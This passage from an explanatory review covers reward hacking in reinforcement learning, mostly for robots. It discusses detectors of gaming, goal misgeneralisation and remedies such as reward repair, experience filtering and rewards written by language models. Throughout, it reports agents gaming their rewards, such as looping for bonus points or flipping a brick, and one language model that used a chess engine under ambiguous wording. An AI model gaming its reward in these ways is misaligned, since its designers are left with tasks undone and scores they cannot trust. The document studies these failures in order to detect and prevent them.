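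A more basic difficulty is that these detectors measure how much a policy differs from the trusted one, and a policy can differ because it is better. A robot that has found a faster route to the dock may set off the same alarm as one that circles at the line. An alarm is therefore a reason to run the other checks, but it does not prove gaming.

### Detecting gaming in single episodes

The first version of *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, July 2025) worked on a larger scale, analysing 15,247 training episodes with six detectors, each aimed at a different kind of gaming. The episodes came from simulated environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo tasks. The detector for specification gaming examined whole episodes, stretches of 50 steps and single steps.

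Experts labelled only 2,156 of the episodes. The other 13,091 got their labels from agreement among the detectors, so testing the detectors on them would be circular. Shihab and colleagues therefore measured accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes. Experts found gaming in 21.3 per cent of these, with a higher rate in Atari (28.7 per cent) than in MuJoCo (16.2 per cent).

The combined detectors had a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 78.4 per cent and a recall (the share of gamed episodes caught) of 81.7 per cent. They would have caught about 375 of 459 gamed episodes and raised about 103 false alarms. A stricter threshold could raise precision to between 85 and 90 per cent, but recall would fall to between 65 and 70 per cent.

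Precision would be far lower where gaming is rare. Those 103 false alarms are about 6 per cent of the episodes without gaming. If a robot gamed its reward in 100 of 10,000 episodes and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, they would catch about 82 gamed episodes and raise about 600 false alarms, so roughly seven out of eight alarms would be wrong.

Shihab and colleagues found that gaming emerged gradually in 67 per cent of cases, suddenly in 24 per cent and on and off in the rest. Pan and colleagues' results might suggest a more abrupt onset, but the two findings are compatible, since Pan and colleagues mostly compared networks of different sizes, while Shihab and colleagues followed training over time. Gradual onset helps an inspector who regularly plots reward against completion.

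The January 2026 revision has a new title and a different central method, and also covers language models. Its Evaluator Stress Test makes controlled changes to whatever a policy might be exploiting, such as a physics bug, and checks that the changes leave the real task intact. The policy's score should then fall if it depended on the bug, but not if it came from doing the task.

For reinforcement learning, the revision uses the same number of expert-labelled episodes and reports exactly the same precision and recall for the stress test as the first version did for its six detectors, so it is hard to tell whether the new method detects gaming any better than the old one. Shihab and colleagues also find that the changes must be redesigned when the method moves between reinforcement learning and language models, whereas tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward carries over directly.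 That tracking needs a measure of the true objective, which on a physical robot may require a person to check, for example, whether the cup is in the sink.

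## How can gaming be told apart from real skill?

An agent that games its reward has usually learned to do something well. In the video game CoastRunners, the boat had to time its circles to reach three targets just as they reappeared. The simulated navigation agent that kept leaving its goal first had to find that goal in an unfamiliar building. Someone who finds high reward without the intended result therefore still has to work out what the agent learned.

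### What it means to learn a task

A robot has genuinely learned a task if it can bring about the outcome its designer intended, and can still do so when incidental features of the scene or the reward change. The arm that flipped a Lego brick fails the first condition. The second condition excludes robots that succeed for a reason that holds only in training.

Suppose a robot arm learns to pick up a cup that always stands on the left of a table. "Go to the cup" and "go to the left" produce the same movements, so even 1,000 successes do not show which rule the arm has learned. Moving the cup to the right can show this, because the two rules then send the arm to opposite sides. If an arm following either rule goes to the wrong side for that rule once in ten attempts, one attempt in which it reaches the moved cup favours "go to the cup" by 9 to 1, and three in a row favour it by 729 to 1.

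*PerturBot* (2026) makes the point that a vision-language-action policy may use the scene and the instruction, or may just repeat an action when a familiar cue appears. More demonstrations do not help if the cue and the right action occur together in all of them. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a way to tell these behaviors apart on a physical AgileX PIPER arm. The training data paired a banana with one combination of camera position and background, and a watermelon with another. In the tests, both fruits lay on the table, and the instruction named the one that the training data had not shown in that setting. An arm that relied on the background would reach for the wrong fruit.

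Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *SimpleVLA-RL* that policies with similar success on their training tasks can differ greatly on other tasks. They trained a simulated arm on nine tasks, either with reinforcement learning or by having it copy more demonstrations. Both methods raised success on those tasks above 90 per cent. On a tenth task, picking up a bowl from between a plate and a small dish, reinforcement learning raised success from 43.3 to 71.8 per cent, while copying more demonstrations lowered it.

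Testing a policy on a new task changes more than the definition requires. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), simulated policies, including one improved by reinforcement learning, almost never succeeded after the researchers replaced the target with a different kind of object. The new object had a different size, shape and weight, so it needed different movements. A robot arm that can pick up only mugs still has a real skill. Which features count as incidental depends on where the designer plans to use the robot.

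Detecting a policy that exploits incidental features of the reward requires a different test. The designer can rescore the policy's rollouts, or train a new policy, with another reasonable measure of the same outcome. An arm that grasps and lifts a brick earns the grasp reward whether the program measures the height of the brick's bottom face or its centre, but an arm that flips the brick earns it only when the program measures the bottom face.

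### Four explanations for unexpected behaviour

When a robot does something its designer did not expect, the reward may have a loophole, as it did for the flipped brick. Or the robot may have found a good solution nobody had considered, as when physical two-wheeled robots drove to a light in reverse.

In a plain failure, the robot has not learned to collect much reward. Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a policy that had seen no demonstrations of five simulated two-armed tasks. The policy never completed a task by chance, so every attempt earned zero reward, and its success rate was still zero after training.

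A control fault can look like gaming. Suppose a robot's wheels are 30 cm apart and the right one turns 10 per cent slower than the policy commands. When the policy commands a straight line, the robot drives in a circle with a radius of 2.85 metres. Its path resembles that of the simulated bicycle that circled to collect reward, but circling does not increase the faulty robot's reward, and its log shows equal commands to both wheels.

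Training can also get stuck at a poor local optimum, a behaviour that small changes make worse although a larger change would improve it. Popov and colleagues' simulated arm, which held its brick and never stacked it, is closer to plain failure than to gaming, because it was doing what the grasp reward was meant to encourage.

The remaining possibility is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's capabilities carry over to new conditions but its goal does not (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*).

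| Explanation | Robot example | Reward in training | Intended outcome in training | After a relevant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Simulated arm flips a brick | High for the grasping stage | Not achieved | Grasp reward disappears if the program measures the brick's centre |
| Inventive solution | Physical robots reverse towards a light (evolutionary search) | High score | Achieved | Robots should still reach the light if it moves |
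| Goal misgeneralisation | Simulated arm reaches for an object's old place | High (here, the arm copied demonstrations instead) | Achieved | Arm moves skilfully to the wrong place |
| Plain failure | Simulated two-armed policy never completes its task | Zero | Not achieved | Still fails |

A policy can fit more than one row, as the drawer-opening policies in *CriticHack* did, so the inspector has to classify individual attempts as well as whole policies.

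### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, using video games. In one game, CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

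The reward had no loophole, because the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. The training levels differed in layout, but the coin was always at the end. Placing it at random in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues counted an attempt as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation if it missed the coin and reached the end. They also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Without this comparison, accidental hits could be mistaken for attempts to get the coin. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would, so they did not ignore it completely.

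Their formal definition requires that the policy earns little reward in the new environment and that its behaviour there still looks goal-directed. The test for the second condition is that, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is a rollout. The left side is the probability of τ averaged over agents that pursue various possible rewards, and the right side is its probability averaged over policies not optimised for anything.

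As a simplified example, suppose an arm starts from a different position each time and can end at any of four bins. The cup is no longer in the left-hand bin, but the arm goes there five times in a row. If an unoptimised arm ends at a random bin, the probability of these five results is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. Now suppose the arm has one of four goals, one for each bin and all equally likely beforehand, and reaches the bin it is aiming for 90 per cent of the time. The probability of the same results is then about 1/4 × 0.9⁵, or 0.15, roughly 150 times higher. Langosco and colleagues calculated such probabilities for a small grid world, but a realistic robot has far too many possible rewards and policies for an exact calculation.

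Robot arms that learn from demonstrations show a similar pattern, though they are only a parallel case because they were not trained with a reward. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) studied simulated policies that had learned to associate an instruction with a familiar place, so the arm still moved towards that place after the object had moved. On one set of tasks with moved objects, a correction that left all the policy's parameters unchanged raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, so the policy must already have had some of the movement skills it needed. Not every miss has this cause, however, as the policy may also have failed to locate the moved object, which is a failure of capability.

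The right repair depends on whether a policy is clumsy or is pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a learned reward model. Better predictions should make the policy less clumsy in new conditions, but if the reward model is biased, they can also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

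The boundary with gaming is not entirely clear, because the specification includes the training environment, and a designer could call the coin's fixed position a flaw in it too. Training rollouts offer a practical way to decide. In CoinRun, every rewarded rollout ended at the coin, as the designers wanted, so an inspector with only the training logs would see nothing wrong. The same inspector could catch the problem in the brick task, where the arm earned reward during training for flipping the brick without grasping it.

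### Pushing a can instead of picking it up

One of Li and colleagues' results is hard to classify as either gaming or invention. RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots, includes a task where an arm must move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the arm grasped the can, moved it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push objects in tasks that required placing one to the left or right of another.

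The reward was 1 if the attempt completed the task and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues call the result "pushcut", describe it as "a more efficient solution", and compare it to the "Aha Moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new ways of reasoning during reinforcement learning. The paper's first version, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), adds that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviours.

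The reward does not depend on efficiency, since a slow success and a fast one both earn 1. Pushing may instead have spread because it worked more often. If grasping, moving and placing each succeed 70 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds 34 per cent of the time, so a push that works 60 per cent of the time earns nearly twice as much on average. The training formula also gives some advantage to speed. It averages over the actions in each attempt, so an action in a 100-step success has twice the weight of one in a 200-step success. The researchers had also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which would have made the policy less likely to abandon the demonstrated grasp.

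Success on the can task rose from 28.1 to 61.2 per cent when training started from a policy that had copied 1,000 demonstrations. Li and colleagues do not report how many of these successes were pushes.

Whether the policy gamed its reward depends on whether grasping was part of the task. The paper's stated objective is to move the can to a position beside the pot, which a push does. But a task description in Baidu's *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a Chinese-language guide to using the simulator, reads "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot" and adds that the robot should grasp the can and move it upward, which a push does not do. However, the guide's list of descriptions also contains programming advice, such as which function to call, so the descriptions may be instructions for producing demonstrations rather than a definition of success.

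The evidence suggests that the push is an inventive solution to the task as Li and colleagues state it. It might not be a good solution in a kitchen, where a push could tip over an open can of soup. All the pushing they describe was in simulation, and their physical trials used other tasks. Putting a low ridge between the can and the pot would be a useful test. If the policy goes back to grasping, it has added a skill, but if it keeps pushing the can into the ridge, it has replaced a general method with one that needs a clear table.

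### A fast but ungainly gait

Whether a behavior is gaming or real skill depends on the task the robot was meant to do. Suppose a legged robot is rewarded only for speed and learns to cross a room quickly while its torso pitches and its arms flail. It has learned its job if it only needs to cross rooms, but if it is meant to carry glasses on a tray, speed was a poor proxy and the robot has gamed it. Judging the simulated humanoid that slid on its hips also requires knowing its intended task.

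Changing the environment can help distinguish gaming from real skill. If a gait collapses when the floor becomes slightly more slippery, it depends on a detail of the training conditions and is not genuine learning, however it looks. But a gait that still works after such changes may still be unacceptable, like the ones that broke the physical soccer robots' knee gears, so the designer also has to decide whether a robust gait is the skill the task called for.

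### Is gaming too vague to define?

The formal definition of hacking compares a proxy with a true reward, but a designer with only a vague intention has no true reward to compare the proxy with. Hoang (2026) reports in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* that a language model used a chess engine in all 20 games when the prompt described a test of "your ability", but in only one of ten when the wording was "your own reasoning". Hoang argues that misreading an ambiguous task differs from breaking a rule. A commenter replied that an AI system that needs such precise wording is itself dangerous.

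The same ambiguity arises with robots and game agents, even when no language is involved. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether they wanted it to find lines or yellow things. The training reward doesn't favour either goal, and a designer might never have thought about the difference.

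Although the boundary is vague, some cases are clear. Someone who asks for two stacked bricks does not want one left upside down on the table. The vague boundary matters more when researchers count cases or test detectors, because the results depend on how they treat the doubtful cases. Pan and colleagues removed ambiguous policies from their detection task, so their scores are weak evidence of how well detectors handle cases like the pushed can.

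Designers can reduce the ambiguity by writing down what counts as success before training. *CriticHack* did this for the drawers by setting distances in millimetres. For the can, a designer could require that it end upright within 5 cm of the pot and state that sliding is allowed. Nobody can then redefine success to suit the result. But written criteria are another specification, with their own loopholes, and they cannot cover behaviour that nobody has imagined. If the same criteria also define the reward, a robot that games the reward will pass the test. Written criteria can also rule out good solutions. A designer who wrote "lift the can" out of habit would have rejected the push.

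The alternative is to show the designer what the robot does and ask whether it is acceptable. This works for behaviour nobody foresaw, but the answer may be biased, because a researcher has a reason to call surprising behaviour a discovery if it makes the robot succeed more often. The designer may also be fooled, as people were by the simulated hand that hovered in front of an object, or may approve a policy that fails only in scenes they haven't seen. The designer and the person who has to clean up spilled soup may also disagree about what is acceptable.

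Using both methods avoids some of these problems. The designer can first write down the criteria and the robot's purpose, then show any unforeseen behaviour to the people who will use the robot, without telling them its score. If they still disagree, it is clearer to say which purpose the behaviour serves than to argue about whether it is gaming. For example, a policy that slides a can across the table serves the purpose of getting the can beside the pot, but not that of picking it up.

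## What prevents gaming, and what does each remedy cost?

Some remedies work against one kind of gaming. Potential-based shaping stops a robot from gaining extra reward by repeating a loop of actions, varying the camera angle exposes tricks that rely on one viewpoint, and resetting objects not named in the task before scoring removes the reward for opening the wrong drawer. Broader remedies change how the reward is calculated, how the robot learns from it, what the robot may do, or who writes the reward. They can require extra attempts, human judgements and computing time, and some rule out good solutions.

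### Paying once, or only at the end

Rewarding each stage of a task only once per attempt removes the gain from repeating it. The robot in the earlier calculation can pass a marker every 4 steps for 1 point or finish in 20 steps for a bonus of 20, with a discount factor of 0.99. If every pass is rewarded, looping forever is worth 24.4 and going straight to the finish is worth 16.4. If only the first pass is rewarded, looping forever is worth 0.96, and the best plan is to pass the marker once and then finish, which is worth 16.7.

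The robot still makes a detour, because going straight to the finish is better only if the finishing bonus exceeds 29.8. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a one-time bonus stops repeated collection but can still change which route is best.

Rewarding the grasp only once would also have helped the simulated arm that held its Lego brick and never stacked it. Letting go would have meant giving up a reward at every step, whereas with a one-time reward the arm would have lost nothing by trying to stack. But an arm that flipped the brick would still have received the grasp reward once.

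If each step is rewarded only once, the program has to record which steps have been rewarded. The policy needs the same information, because it determines whether visiting a marker will still earn a reward. The designer also has to decide what happens when a robot undoes a step. A robot that has been rewarded for placing a cup could knock it over without losing any reward. Taking the reward back when the step is undone removes this loophole and makes the bonus much like potential-based shaping.

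A stricter option is to reward only the finished task, which leaves no intermediate reward to exploit. This makes exploration harder. Wang and colleagues measured the effect in DoorKey, a simulated grid task in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With only the final reward, agents succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on a 5×5 grid by the end of 3,000 training attempts, but 2.3 per cent of the time on an 8×8 grid.

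Demonstrations reduce the number of attempts a policy needs to reach its first success, which averages 1/p if each attempt succeeds with probability p. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row among three actions, a policy that moves at random needs about 3.5 billion attempts on average. A policy that has copied demonstrations well enough to make each choice correctly 80 per cent of the time needs about 87 attempts. The simulated two-armed policies in *SimpleVLA-RL* fit this pattern. When rewarded only for success, the ones that had copied demonstrations improved, and the one that had seen none never completed a task.

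However, someone has to collect the demonstrations, and the policy may start with unwanted behavior. The drawer-opening policy in *CriticHack* sometimes opened the wrong drawer before any reinforcement learning. Training made this error clearly more common only when a learned judge supplied the reward, so a reward given only at the end of the task needs an accurate check for success.

### Repairing a reward with human comparisons

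A designer who already has a flawed reward can keep it and learn a correction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their method preference-based reward repair. The repaired reward is

r̂ = r_proxy + g

Here g is a neural network whose output starts at zero. The method also needs a reference policy for comparison, such as one that has copied a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

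1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record rollouts from that policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which rollout in each pair is better.
4. Retrain g on all the comparisons collected so far.

A comparison shows that the reward is wrong without showing how to fix it. In this invented example, the reference policy holds a brick:

| Behaviour | Original reward | True value |
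|---|---|---|
| Flip the brick | 10 | 0 |
| Stack the brick | 8 | 10 |
| Hold the brick | 4 | 3 |

The trained policy flips the brick, and the person prefers holding it. If the correction lowers the reward for flipping below 4, the next policy will stack. If it instead raises the reward for holding above 10, the next policy will hold the brick and may never try stacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore train g to minimise

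L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual penalty for failing to predict the person's choices. L⁺ penalises any correction to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. For pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, L⁻ penalises corrections to the better rollout, which pushes the method towards lowering the reward of the worse one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually override the assumptions behind L⁺ and L⁻.

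The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, none of which involves controlling a robot's body:

| Simulated task | Flaw in the original reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Visiting a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Average speed rises when cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Giving insulin | Saving money counts for more than health | 1,521 |
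| Setting pandemic restrictions | The political cost of lockdowns is missing | 6,241 |

The method compares every rollout from one policy with every rollout from the other, so 38 rollouts, 19 from each policy, are enough for a round of 361 comparisons. At an assumed ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about an hour for 361 and more than 17 hours for 6,241. In these tests, the researchers generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than collecting them from people.

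After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced much better policies than rewards learned from scratch on three of the four tasks, and equally good ones on the traffic task. The final policies also outperformed the reference policy on all four. Repair worked about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the original reward with a random network in the tomato task, repair failed to reach near-optimal performance.

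Repair can also stop too early. Suppose the original reward gives 8 for stacking the brick crookedly and 6 for stacking it squarely. After the first correction, the policy stacks crookedly. The person prefers this to holding the brick, and the reward for it is also higher, so the correction does not change and the policy never stacks squarely. The paper proves that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free preferences and does not guarantee the best policy. When the researchers doubled the noise in the tomato task, so that a choice previously right 90 per cent of the time was right only 75 per cent, performance fell.

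Cao and colleagues got good results with a similar correction on robot manipulation in 2025. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect it worked because the original rewards already led those robots towards the task. On the tomato grid, the same approach kept collecting comparisons near the sprinkler and learned little about the rest of the grid.

### Choosing which experiences to learn from

Another remedy leaves the reward unchanged and filters the experiences the robot learns from. Many algorithms store each experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) and train on random samples from the store. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes a check on which experiences enter the store.

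The method, MCVL, first trains a reward model on experiences without gaming. When a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, MCVL makes two copies of the robot's networks. It trains one copy with the new experience included and the other without it, for the same number of updates. It then runs both resulting policies and scores each with

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

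R is the reward model's prediction, and Q is the robot's current estimate of all later reward. MCVL keeps the experience only if learning from it does not lower the score. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the attempt.

In one test, a simulated arm had 50 steps to reach a target and lost reward for distance from the target and for effort. It received a single bonus of 50 if its tip stayed in a fixed region for 15 steps in a row. If that region is 20 cm from the target, staying there loses 0.2 points per step, or 10 in total, so the arm's return is 40 with the bonus. If going to the target instead gives a return of −2, a standard algorithm will learn to collect the bonus. The reward model was trained without the bonus, so it scores staying in the region at about −10 and going to the target at about −2, and MCVL rejects the experience.

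In the locomotion test, the simulated four-legged robot received a false bonus only when it hit the ground with a force above 400 while moving faster than 3.5 units. Each such step earned at least 4,000 points, while normal walking earned only a few. Over ten training runs per task, MCVL's policies performed about as well on the intended reward as policies trained directly on it. MCVL increased training time from 75 to 135 minutes for the arm and from 68 to 206 minutes for the four-legged robot.

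These results depend on initial data that is free of gaming. Random movement was good enough in the robot tests because it hardly ever triggered the bonuses, but for the grid tasks the researchers had to build safe versions of the environment. MCVL also has to run two policies for every check. The robot tests used the simulator itself for this, but a physical robot would need a good world model instead. The check also ignores small surprises in reward, so in the four-legged task it could have missed a false bonus of less than 2 points per step.

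The reward model must also give gaming a low score. According to the paper, MCVL might not stop the loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, because the reward model could learn to give hitting targets a high score and then score hitting them forever highly too.

A much simpler remedy did nearly as well. The researchers trained a reward model on the initial data, froze it, and used its predictions in place of the observed reward, without checking new experiences. This matched training on the intended reward in five of seven tasks, including all three with simulated robots, but was somewhat less reliable than MCVL. On the four-legged robot, three of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the intended reward, compared with two for MCVL, and one policy exploited errors in the frozen model. In a grid task where the initial data did not capture the reward well, performance collapsed without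 the check.

### Learning what the robot must not do

Designers often find it easier to write down what a robot should achieve than everything it should avoid. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the method of Anwar and colleagues, infers the prohibitions from demonstrations in which an expert passes up reward. If a demonstrator could earn more reward by moving back and forth on one tile but drives round the track instead, moving back and forth is probably prohibited.

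The method models the probability of a demonstrated rollout τ as proportional to

exp(βr(τ)) × ζ(s₁, a₁) × ζ(s₂, a₂) × …

Here r(τ) is the rollout's return, and β describes how consistently the expert seeks reward. The network ζ gives each action in each state a value near 1 if the action seems acceptable and near 0 if it seems forbidden. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the policy learns to get reward while avoiding actions with low ζ. In the second, ζ rises for the expert's actions and falls for actions that only the policy takes. An extra term keeps the number of prohibitions small.

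On the simulated track, this brought the agent up to the expert's performance. Anwar and colleagues also tested two simulated robots that were rewarded for distance and could move backwards more easily than forwards. The demonstrations never went more than 3 units behind the starting point, and the robots learned to stay within that limit. The limit learned with the four-legged robot also worked for a version with two disabled legs and for a simple point-shaped robot with a different reward. Constraints learned by two rival methods were so restrictive that, when transferred to the same two robots, they led to less reward than training without constraints.

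The method requires expert demonstrations and may forbid useful actions that they leave out. If an expert always lifts a can, the method may forbid pushing it, which would rule out the push that a simulated two-armed robot found. Each prohibition also applies to a single action in a particular state. The simulated bicycle circled by ordinary steering, so the method could stop it only if the expert never steered that way in those places. The formula is exact only where the same action always has the same result, which is not true of a physical robot.

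### Rewards written by language models

People usually write rewards by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues (2023), cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92 per cent of researchers and practitioners said they worked this way, and 89 per cent said their rewards were not the best possible. Booth and colleagues warn in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this process can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm.

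The marker example shows how this could happen. With a discount factor of 0.95, a bonus of 20 makes the robot finish, since anything above 12.2 is enough. If another designer reuses the same reward with a discount factor of 0.99, the robot loops, because the bonus now has to exceed 29.8.

Eureka automated the trial and error. It gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards. Eureka trained a policy on each and scored the result with a separate fitness function, such as whether the task was done. It then gave GPT-4 the best candidate, with a record of how each reward term had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. It did five rounds in each of five independent runs, for a total of 400 candidates per task. The final rewards did at least as well as expert-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated tasks. *Weights or Skills?*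 (2026) reports that *DrEureka*, a successor that also chooses how to vary the simulator's physics, produced policies that could walk on physical robots without further training there.

The fitness function gives some protection, because a candidate that rewards a robot for looping will usually score badly if only finished tasks count. But a search through 400 candidates will also favour any that exploit a flaw in the fitness function. Ma and colleagues' evaluation could also miss gaming that appears late in training, because it used each policy's best score from ten checkpoints. And since every candidate was used with the same training algorithm, the search could overfit to that algorithm, as a person designing rewards might.

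A robot can also complete the task in the wrong way. *RDA* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5 writes rewards and revises them after reviewing video of the trained robot. On simulated humanoid tasks, it succeeded about as often as a Eureka-style search that used only numbers. The resulting behaviour followed the instructions more closely (0.70 against 0.47), according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Another language model judged the videos, so these scores may contain the errors of learned judges.

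Wang and colleagues studied how such rewards fail by having Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards, mostly for grid tasks. The two common faults were misreading the simulator's code and "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates shaping reward without completing the task. In one task that needed no shaping, a reward written in a single attempt lowered success from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent, although results varied widely between runs. In the 8×8 DoorKey task, nearly all the variation came from differences between the rewards the model wrote.

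Wang and colleagues run a short training test and flag any reward that produces a high return with few successes. The language model then receives the warning and revises the reward. With up to three revisions, success on the 8×8 DoorKey task reached 97.6 per cent. Much of the gain came from telling the model which faults to look for. When the researchers gave it that list from the start and repeated the experiment with three language models on two tasks, none of the six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. The warning also misfired on simulated locomotion, which has no clear moment of success.

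A student project at Stanford found a similar pattern on a simulated Fetch arm that slides a puck to a target. The first reward function GPT-4o wrote depended on distance and effort, with no bonus for success. The arm succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts with that reward, and in 64 per cent after Eureka-style revision of the reward.

The evidence suggests that language models readily write rewards with new loopholes, and that testing against the outcome removes many of them. How a reward is tested matters more than who or what wrote it. In the Eureka-style baseline of *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra builds both the reward and the evaluator, so one misunderstanding of the task could affect both. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that people can compare reward code line by line, which they cannot do with changes to a network's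 weights. Searching for a reward takes a lot of compute, however, because each candidate needs a full training run rather than a single trial, as in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026).

### Does patching ever finish?

A designer who closes one loophole may open another. Suppose a reward has 5 loopholes and each fix creates m new ones on average. If m is below 1, the expected number of fixes needed to close every loophole is 5 / (1 − m), or 10 when m is 0.5 and 50 when m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite. The argument over patching is largely about the size of m, which nobody seems to have measured for robots.

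*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives a reason to expect new loopholes, since every added shaping term is something else for a policy to exploit. In Krcah's simulated jumping creatures, for example, a new height measure stopped the tall towers but led to somersaults. Learning a reward from comparisons does not avoid the problem either. In the tomato task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a reward learned from scratch still had a loop after 1,800 comparisons. Rollouts that visited more tomatoes had won every comparison, so the learned reward went up each time the agent entered a tomato's square, and the agent stayed at one tomato.

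A fix can also make the task too hard to learn. In the Stanford project, penalties for abrupt or forceful movement cut the success rate for picking up and placing an object from 52 to 3 per cent. Scoring each step by the lowest of three rewards, so that the agent would have to game all three at once, cut the success rate to 4 per cent.

Some repairs have lasted. The simulated navigation agent improved steadily after its designers corrected the turning reward. This fix worked against every loop of that kind because it changed the form of the reward instead of penalising one route. Cabi and colleagues' physical arm typically needed two or three rounds of correction per task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards for longer than before, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks.

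In the insulin task, performance eventually got worse. A repaired reward may still contain loopholes that policies find only with longer training than was used during the repair. Under Skalse and colleagues' strict definition, almost any reward that differs from the true one is hackable, so patching can at best remove the loopholes that policies would find in a given amount of training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest training a new policy for about as long as the policies used to repair its reward.
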